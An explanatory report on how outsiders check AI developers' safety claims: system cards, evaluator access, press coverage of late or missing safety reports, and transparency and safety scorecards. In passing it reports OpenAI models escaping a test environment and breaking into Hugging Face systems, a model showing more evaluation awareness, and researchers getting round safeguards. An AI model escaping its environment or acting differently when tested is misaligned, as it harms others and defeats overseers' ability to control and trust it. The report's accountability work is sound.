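# Third-Party Evaluation of AI Developers' Safety Claims Across Successive Releases

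## What third parties can check when a model is released

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build general-purpose AI models and publish safety claims with each new one. A company may claim that the model lacks some dangerous ability, that it passed certain tests, that filters block certain requests, or that staff followed the company's own rules before release. In third-party evaluation, people outside the company check these claims. They work for research non-profits, government institutes, universities or commercial testing firms, and do not answer to the company, although it sometimes pays them.

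Developers still do most of the testing themselves. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Outside evaluators have since taken on a larger role, but Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

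### From training to the first updates

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable 5 is open to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about topics such as biological weapons or hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards and is available to a small group of vetted partners.

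Anthropic trained the model on web text, public and private datasets and text from other models, then trained it further towards the behaviour the company wanted. It published a few paragraphs about this process but kept the data, the training logs and the intermediate versions, or snapshots, private. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to disclose mistakes. In this case, Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had caused a small fraction of the training to act on the model's written reasoning as well. Developers try to avoid this so that the model does not learn to disguise its reasoning.

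Before release, Anthropic staff used a near-final version of the model for their daily work while other teams tested several snapshots. One snapshot was a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do. The public sees scores, charts and a few selected transcripts, including five failures from a sample of 886 internal uses. Anthropic has not published the rest of the sample. It also withholds, for competitive reasons, some of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research, even though one of its safety conclusions partly rests on them.

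Outside evaluators got access late and only for a short time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received a snapshot of the model and a small amount of extra information. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and one open-ended research task, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR added that its tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

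Specialists at the company wrote up their findings, colleagues commented on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment about risk. Outside readers see the conclusion and the reasons for it, but not the drafts or internal objections.

The public record consists of three kinds of document. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 is more than 300 pages long. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. In a risk report, a company uses evidence to argue that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports on their own schedule, and each covers all its current models. The documents can come out at different times. The changelog of Anthropic's *System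 Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows that a separate report on sabotage risk came out several days after the card.

Anthropic kept changing Fable 5's safeguards after release. The original Fable 5 card described a safeguard that quietly made the model's answers less effective when people used it to build rival AI systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the passage, including the statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with one that hands the request to an older model, and had rewritten the card to match. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more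 than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, had tested both the old and the new safeguards. On 7 August Anthropic loosened its biology filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions were diverted to a weaker model.

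### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), found that people in the field use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, which leads to mismatched expectations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that distinguish these terms. The claim "this model cannot meaningfully help a novice build a weapon" can illustrate how they differ.

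Anthropic has a threshold for roughly this. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 crosses the threshold and treats it as though it does. The claim for Fable 5 is therefore now about its safeguards rather than the model itself, namely that the classifiers prevent the novice from succeeding.

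On a multiple-choice virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet, and outside experts graded the plans. These results bear on the claim but don't settle it. In the card's human trials, every participant either was a PhD scientist or worked on a team with one, so none of the trials measured a novice directly, and applying the results to novices requires a further argument.

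To verify a safety claim, a third party would rerun the tests, try to get around Fable 5's classifiers, and confirm that the tested version matches the released one. Anthropic ran its automated tests for known biological weapons on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It expected that snapshot to be broadly similar to the final model but did not compare them directly. A third party with access to both could make that comparison.

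Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean verification combined with comparison against a stated standard, using information the public does not have. An auditor would hold Anthropic to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The auditor would check whether the responsible officer had the weapons results before deciding, who is exempt from the classifiers and who approved the exemptions, and whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without classifiers. This requires decision records and interviews as well as tests. Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An audit is still limited by its standard, because a company can comply fully with a weak rule.

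### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an outsider can conclude about a model depends heavily on how much access they have to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes the usual three levels of access in detail.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What the outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
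| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, or with refusals and filters switched off | The model can do what it did in the test; a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly |
| Grey-box | Also see the probability the model gives each possible next word, view some internal activity, and retrain the model on chosen examples | Closer estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, and of the most the model can do |
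| White-box | Inspect and alter all the internal workings, retrain towards any goal, and examine the filters separately | The best available evidence on whether an ability is hidden or absent |

A single black-box test can refute the claim that a model cannot help with weapons, if the model guides a novice through a step they previously could not do. No number of failed attempts to get such help can prove the claim, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible requests, and the results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most the model can do. Retraining the model on relevant examples gives a firmer upper limit on its abilities. White-box methods go further by interfering with the model's internal activity, and they have uncovered abilities that questions and answers alone missed.

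Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. An outsider who can read internal signals may be able to reconstruct trade secrets or, in extreme cases, parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

Not everyone defines white-, grey- and black-box access the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, defines a grey-box investigator as one who has a deployed system's logs, instructions and tool records but cannot see any of the model's internals.

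A lack of time or background information also limits what third parties can check. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, had about a week, which was too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Even full access to a model doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules. Outsiders need access to the company's records and staff to check that.

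### Why one check does not last

A third party's findings can go out of date because developers release new models and change their safeguards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5. Even without a new model, a test of the June biology filters would be weak evidence about the September product, because the filters, on which the novice claim rests, changed in August.

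Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model in the test, which includes its tools, memory, instructions and budget. The hardware can matter too. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must make a small language model train faster, and its score is the speed-up it achieves. In 2026 the company discovered that earlier runs had used different types of processor, so it reran ten models on the same type. For the eight with published scores, the new scores differed from the old by −0.5% to +59%. Mythos 5 scored 69.6 on the corrected test, which is 64% higher than the published score of its predecessor, Mythos Preview (42.4), but only 14% higher than that model's rerun score (60.8).

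Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research ability, and the company no longer relies on them for that purpose. A model may also recognize that it could be in a test, which can change how it behaves. Anthropic saw more of this evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 than in earlier models.

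Finally, companies rewrite the standard, which someone comparing only the verdicts from one system card to the next would miss. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy had narrowed the threshold for novel weapons, meaning ones that do not yet exist. By his account, the threshold used to cover a model that could significantly help threat actors, and now covers only one that can replace scarce, world-class specialists. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 falls short of the new threshold, but also wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That would arguably have put the model over the old threshold, as Mowshowitz describes it.

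Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They propose reviewing governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring live behaviour automatically.

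### What makes repeated checks comparable

Frequent evaluations are of little use if each one measures something different. The questions have to stay the same even when the tests are no longer useful and need replacing. Evaluators can maintain that continuity by running old and new tests side by side for a while, or by running the new test on older models, as Anthropic did with its processor fix. Third parties can do this only while the developer gives them access to the older models.

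The method requires a record of the model version, the harness, the number of attempts, and the safeguards that were on. Bogen adds that evaluators should decide what result would count as worrying before they run the test, which makes it harder to explain away a bad score afterwards. Coverage should be the same for every developer, because otherwise the company that admits the most testers will appear to have the most problems. Results should be published whatever they show. If a developer can withhold unfavorable results, a series of good reports may only reflect which results it chose to release.

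Five questions bring out how much any particular check is worth.

1. What does the outsider see? This covers the depth of access to the model, the internal documents, and whether the version tested is the one people use.
2. How often do they look? A single visit before launch would have missed all of Fable 5's changes over the summer.
3. Who pays? Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but warn that an auditor who hopes for repeat business may still go easy on the client.
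4. What is published? Anthropic chose which passage of METR's assessment to print in its card. An evaluator free to publish in full is in a stronger position.
5. What follows from a bad finding? In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Bogen and two colleagues warn that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The consequences of a finding can differ enormously. Anthropic weighed METR's caveats in its own risk assessment and went ahead with the launch, whereas the Amazon researchers' report took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, because a government chose to act on it.

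## Press coverage of missing and late safety reports

The easiest outside check on a safety claim is to look for the document that should contain it. A reporter can do this within hours of a release, without access to the model or funding from the developer. Since early 2025, journalists have repeatedly found that a leading company had launched a model with no system card, or with one that omitted something the company had promised.

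### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April, that Google had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google spokesperson had told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the card would come with the production version because this release was "experimental". According to TIME, Google had by then opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

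Google published the model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. TIME counted eight pages and Fortune six, and the card contained little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called it "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that Google had either not finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results, but he could not tell which. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. A longer report followed in late June.

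Press attention probably led Google to publish the card earlier, but nobody has shown that it did. Google was already calling the report "forthcoming" before the first story ran, although it did so in reply to a reporter. However, Doshi had linked the card's release to the production version, and Google published it while still calling the model a "preview".

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, of a breach of trust. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. In a statement printed in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was keeping its commitments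 and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked Gemini 2.5.

In April Google did not answer Fortune's questions about government testing. When TIME asked later, Google said that it had given the institute access only after the release, and that its other testers included the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This is the clearest case of reporting that led to a disclosure.

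### Shortened testing and GPT-4.1

On 11 April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to examine new models, down from months. System cards alone did not provide this information. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Charnock and colleagues later found that outside evaluators of two Anthropic models had about a week, which suggests that short testing periods were not unique to OpenAI.

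OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April with a system card. A reporter who only checked for missing documents would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on Monday 14 April without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted the OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo the next day, who said the company would not write one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had some grounds for this, because its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model in which its own tests had found risks below the threshold for withholding a release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that, without a report, outsiders could not know whether the newer model had crossed that threshold.

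OpenAI did not go on to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. When it brought the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers in May, TechCrunch (2025) mentioned the earlier criticism of this omission. OpenAI had explained its decision to reporters but had not changed it.

Outside testing filled a little of the gap. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested GPT-4.1 in April and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to get past safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. The evidence is black-box, and SplxAI sells testing services. The test also compared GPT-4.1 with another model, whereas a system card would have measured it against OpenAI's own danger thresholds.

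### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025 in a livestream about its benchmark scores, which Axios covered the next day in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). By 12 July, Willison had noted on his blog that Grok 4 had no model card. On 17 July, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not answered her questions about whether a card existed or would be published. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

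xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It contained information that users and regulators would have wanted in July. On text questions from a virology test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer app, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, Grok 4 did so on 43% of the questions.

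xAI did not explain why it published the card when it did. Criticism is one likely reason. Another is the European Union's AI Act, part of which took effect that same month, and the card mentions customers in the EU. Whatever the cause, the company's practice changed. It issued xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, and was still publishing cards in the summer of 2026.

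### OpenAI and California's SB 53

By 2026, disputes were more about whether a company had followed its own rules than whether it had published a card. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, with a card, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes the model as the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) covered the rating on the day of the release.

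Five days later, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a small non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra safeguards its safety framework requires at the High level. These are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

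OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber risk and long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

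A reporter could present both readings of the framework to the public but could not determine which was right. Finding out how long the model could work alone would have required testing it. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident does not show that OpenAI was wrong in February.

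California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the Hugging Face attack and cites unfair-competition and nuisance law on its first page. Nobody has established a link between the suit and the allegations about GPT-5.3-Codex.

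Meanwhile, the Midas Project had found a simpler omission. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. On 14 September, Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the June preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September.

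OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements. It had rated Astra under the older framework, at the highest level for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, so those ratings could not replace the missing tier.

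| Model | Released | Early coverage | What critics said was missing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 3 April | System card | Short card on 16 April, 17 more pages on 28 April |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 15 April | System card | No system card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Blog by 12 July, Fortune on 17 July | System card | Card dated 20 August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 10 February | Safeguards under OpenAI's framework | OpenAI denied a breach |
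| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 14 September | Risk tiers under OpenAI's framework | OpenAI denied a breach |

### How far coverage moves companies

All five episodes drew press coverage, so they cannot show what companies would have done without it. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and, by TIME's count, published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's with Gemini. Three weeks may simply have been the usual delay for a late report that spring.

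Research on facial analysis software gives firmer evidence that public exposure can change AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Because nobody had measured those two at the start, some of the difference between them and the audited companies may predate the audit.

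Those auditors published an error rate that anyone with access to the software could measure again. Most reporting on system cards is not based on a measurement like this. A company can respond to a story about a missing card by publishing one with little detail, and the reporter has no simple way to tell how much has improved.

Press coverage gets companies to commit to positions publicly. Before April 2025, few people outside OpenAI could have known that it would exempt a model from a system card for not being "frontier". OpenAI's February 2026 statement about long-range autonomy gave critics a specific claim to return to in July. Reporters also notice when a company changes its rules. Kahn and Nolan's April 2025 story on Gemini mentioned that OpenAI had just removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before release.

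### What reporters miss

Press coverage concentrates on famous companies, and not always because they behave worst. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group chose Google for the parliamentary letter because of its proximity (DeepMind is headquartered in London). He was also concerned about other companies. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini, but Fortune gave it only a sentence or two in its reports on Google.

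Companies also release far more models than reporters can follow. By September 2026, Google had released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). The research firm SemiAnalysis made a count that ordinary news coverage doesn't provide, checking 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to the China Economic Review article *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813, though the companies may have tested those models privately.

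Some of those models may not have been powerful enough to need a report, but the count shows how little readers can infer from a handful of stories. If nobody writes about a release, readers cannot tell whether the company published a good card, a bad one, or none at all.

A weak model card takes much longer to criticise than a missing one, because someone has to compare the weak card with another source. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that month (on the 28th, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*). The company's own documents showed that the model violated the new policy. The Information reported the violation about a month later and credited the discovery to AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman.

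xAI's later model cards show how easily a change of emphasis can go unnoticed. In 2025, the company published Grok 4's virology scores alongside the experts' 22.1% and called the model's biology skills expert-level. The company now also uses the name SpaceXAI, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported 65.5% on the virology test and described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", with neither the experts' score nor the threshold beside that result. The scores in the two cards are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 results cover only text questions. But a reporter checking for a card on launch day would have found one with a section on biology, and would have needed the previous year's card to see that the experts' score had been dropped.

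People who read a safety report on launch day may also be relying on wrong figures. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) came out on 12 August 2026, and five days later the company corrected the results of four tests, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. The changelog lists the tests but not the size or direction of the corrections. Readers need a saved copy of the first version to tell whether the corrections made the model look safer or more dangerous.

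Reporters often have little information beyond what a company chooses to tell them. In August 2025, Fortune reported that the UK institute had tested Gemini, while TIME reported that the testing began only after the model's public release. Both accounts were true, but only TIME's addressed whether the government had examined the model before release. xAI gave no answer about Grok 4, so the only evidence of testing was a post by the company's own adviser. When OpenAI disputed the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune moved the denial higher in the story and rewrote the headline around it, which was fair to OpenAI but didn't help readers determine who was right.

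News outlets also do a poor job of checking each new release the way they checked the last. OpenAI left out the risk tiers in June and July 2026, but Fortune didn't report this until September, after the third release. Outlets may also report a document as missing when it has already been published. On 29 August 2025, TIME wrote that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, but the card is dated nine days earlier. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date suggests. Both TIME and Fortune also dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

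The little continuity in this coverage depends on very few people. Beatrice Nolan wrote or co-wrote Fortune's main stories on Gemini, Grok 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing tiers. The Midas Project supplied the analysis behind both SB 53 stories. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed the group for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, apparently on the theory that large competitors were backing such groups. Johnston said that if the company had simply asked whether Musk was funding him, he would gladly have told it no.

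## Scorecards built from public documents

Scorecard teams assess every developer on the same questions and repeat the assessment at intervals, which reporters rarely have time to do. They read system cards, policies and company websites, so they don't need access to a model or its developer's permission. Two scorecards have been through several editions. A team based at Stanford University runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), experts grade how responsibly companies behave.

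### How the transparency index works

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other companies can build products on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to measure whether the developers of these models become more or less transparent over time. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. "Model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and "downstream" indicators cover how people get and use it. The index scores each company on one flagship model.

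Each indicator has a definition and notes on what would satisfy it. One covers whether the company names the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release. A company that names them can earn the point regardless of what those evaluators found.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two team members independently score each of 13 companies on every indicator. The two agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent every company its scores and allowed a week for a first reply. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, about a quarter of the final average score, so a company that doesn't reply can end up with a much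 lower score.

### Why the average rose and fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The method and the list of companies changed each time.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 reworked, 55 new |
| Who gathered the information | Index team | Companies | Companies for 7, index team for 6 |
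| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The rise in 2024 came mostly from new disclosure. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen of the 19 companies did so, and each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Three companies entered the same model as in 2023. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, while Meta gained six for Llama 2 and OpenAI one for GPT-4. AI21 Labs gained the most because it disclosed far more about its model than before. None of the three models had become safer or more dangerous in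 the six months between the two indexes.

More than half of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from changes in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, according to the published scores, a drop of about six points. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by another eight or nine points. The rest of the fall came from the departure of five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

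Even the six-point drop has several causes. The team made many indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities vaguely, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Anthropic and Mistral had submitted their own reports in 2024 but did not in 2025, so the team compiled reports for them from public sources. Reports written by the team scored about half as much as those written by companies. Part of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, because companies that sent no report also did somewhat worse on six indicators that anyone can check publicly, earning 3.5 points against 4.6 for companies that sent one.

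Comparing a company's answers to the same question in different years gives firmer evidence that it is disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Only two of the nine returning companies, IBM and Writer, improved their scores. IBM's 95 is the highest in the index's history.

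Few of the 100 indicators bear directly on safety claims, and companies did poorly on several that do. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work, and none released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Google did not name the outside parties it had contracted to evaluate risks, though the British parliamentarians had asked it to.

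### One indicator, two releases

The 2025 index gives a developer a point for disclosing how it enforces its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 earns the point because it describes human reviewers, automated classifiers that flag forbidden content, and penalties ranging from a warning to a ban. Wan and colleagues found much less in the card for o3, released two years later. They quote a line explaining that the model can refuse to use its image generator if a request may break OpenAI's policies. Refusing to use one tool is not a method for policing customers, so o3 scores zero, and Wan and colleagues treat the change as a step backwards.

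Comparing the two passages takes minutes. It takes much longer to confirm that OpenAI has not put the answer somewhere else, such as a help page or a blog post. Wan and colleagues report that gathering information on six companies took their team weeks of work. If that meant ten 40-hour weeks in total, each of the 600 answers took 40 minutes. They also tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For the average company, it found extra information on 13 indicators, but on eight it missed something the team had found. Experts still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant.

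The zero is weak evidence of how OpenAI polices its customers. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with regular reports on how it disrupts malicious use, so enforcement evidently continued when the system card stopped mentioning it. The GPT-4 passage is also weak evidence that enforcement worked. It gave no figures for how much misuse the classifiers caught or how many accounts OpenAI banned, and it would have earned the point even if the classifiers had missed most of the misuse. A separate indicator in the 2025 index covers enforcement statistics, and neither passage satisfies it.

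### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024 and now aims to publish two a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company plans to keep control of AI that might threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

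The evidence covers 37 indicators and comes from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a voluntary survey of the companies. Five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

Seven experts then give each company a letter grade in each domain, with written reasons. The 2026 panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The panellists are volunteers who grade against absolute standards and decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute that publishes the scorecard averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects seven Cs or a split between As and Fs.

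The 2024 grades below come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | Late 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 (score) | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
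| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) | D | F |

Letter grades can make small differences in score look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. If the overall score is a plain average of seven experts' grades in six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step each would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. The company had been publishing model cards since August 2025, so a scorer who only counted documents would have seen improvement. The panel instead found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to decisions about release. Meta moved up from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe. But it also notes that Meta's reasonable-looking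 whistleblower policy sits alongside active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. A scorecard based only on Meta's own documents would have missed that.

### Trackers of promises and policy changes

Other projects record whether companies keep their commitments. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, grades OpenAI against the agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it restructured. The agreement gave OpenAI's non-profit parent a year to appoint one more director with no seat on the board of the for-profit company. The parent appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. The site acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement, which anyone can confirm, but in the campaigners' opinion it did not satisfy the intent, because nine of the parent's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

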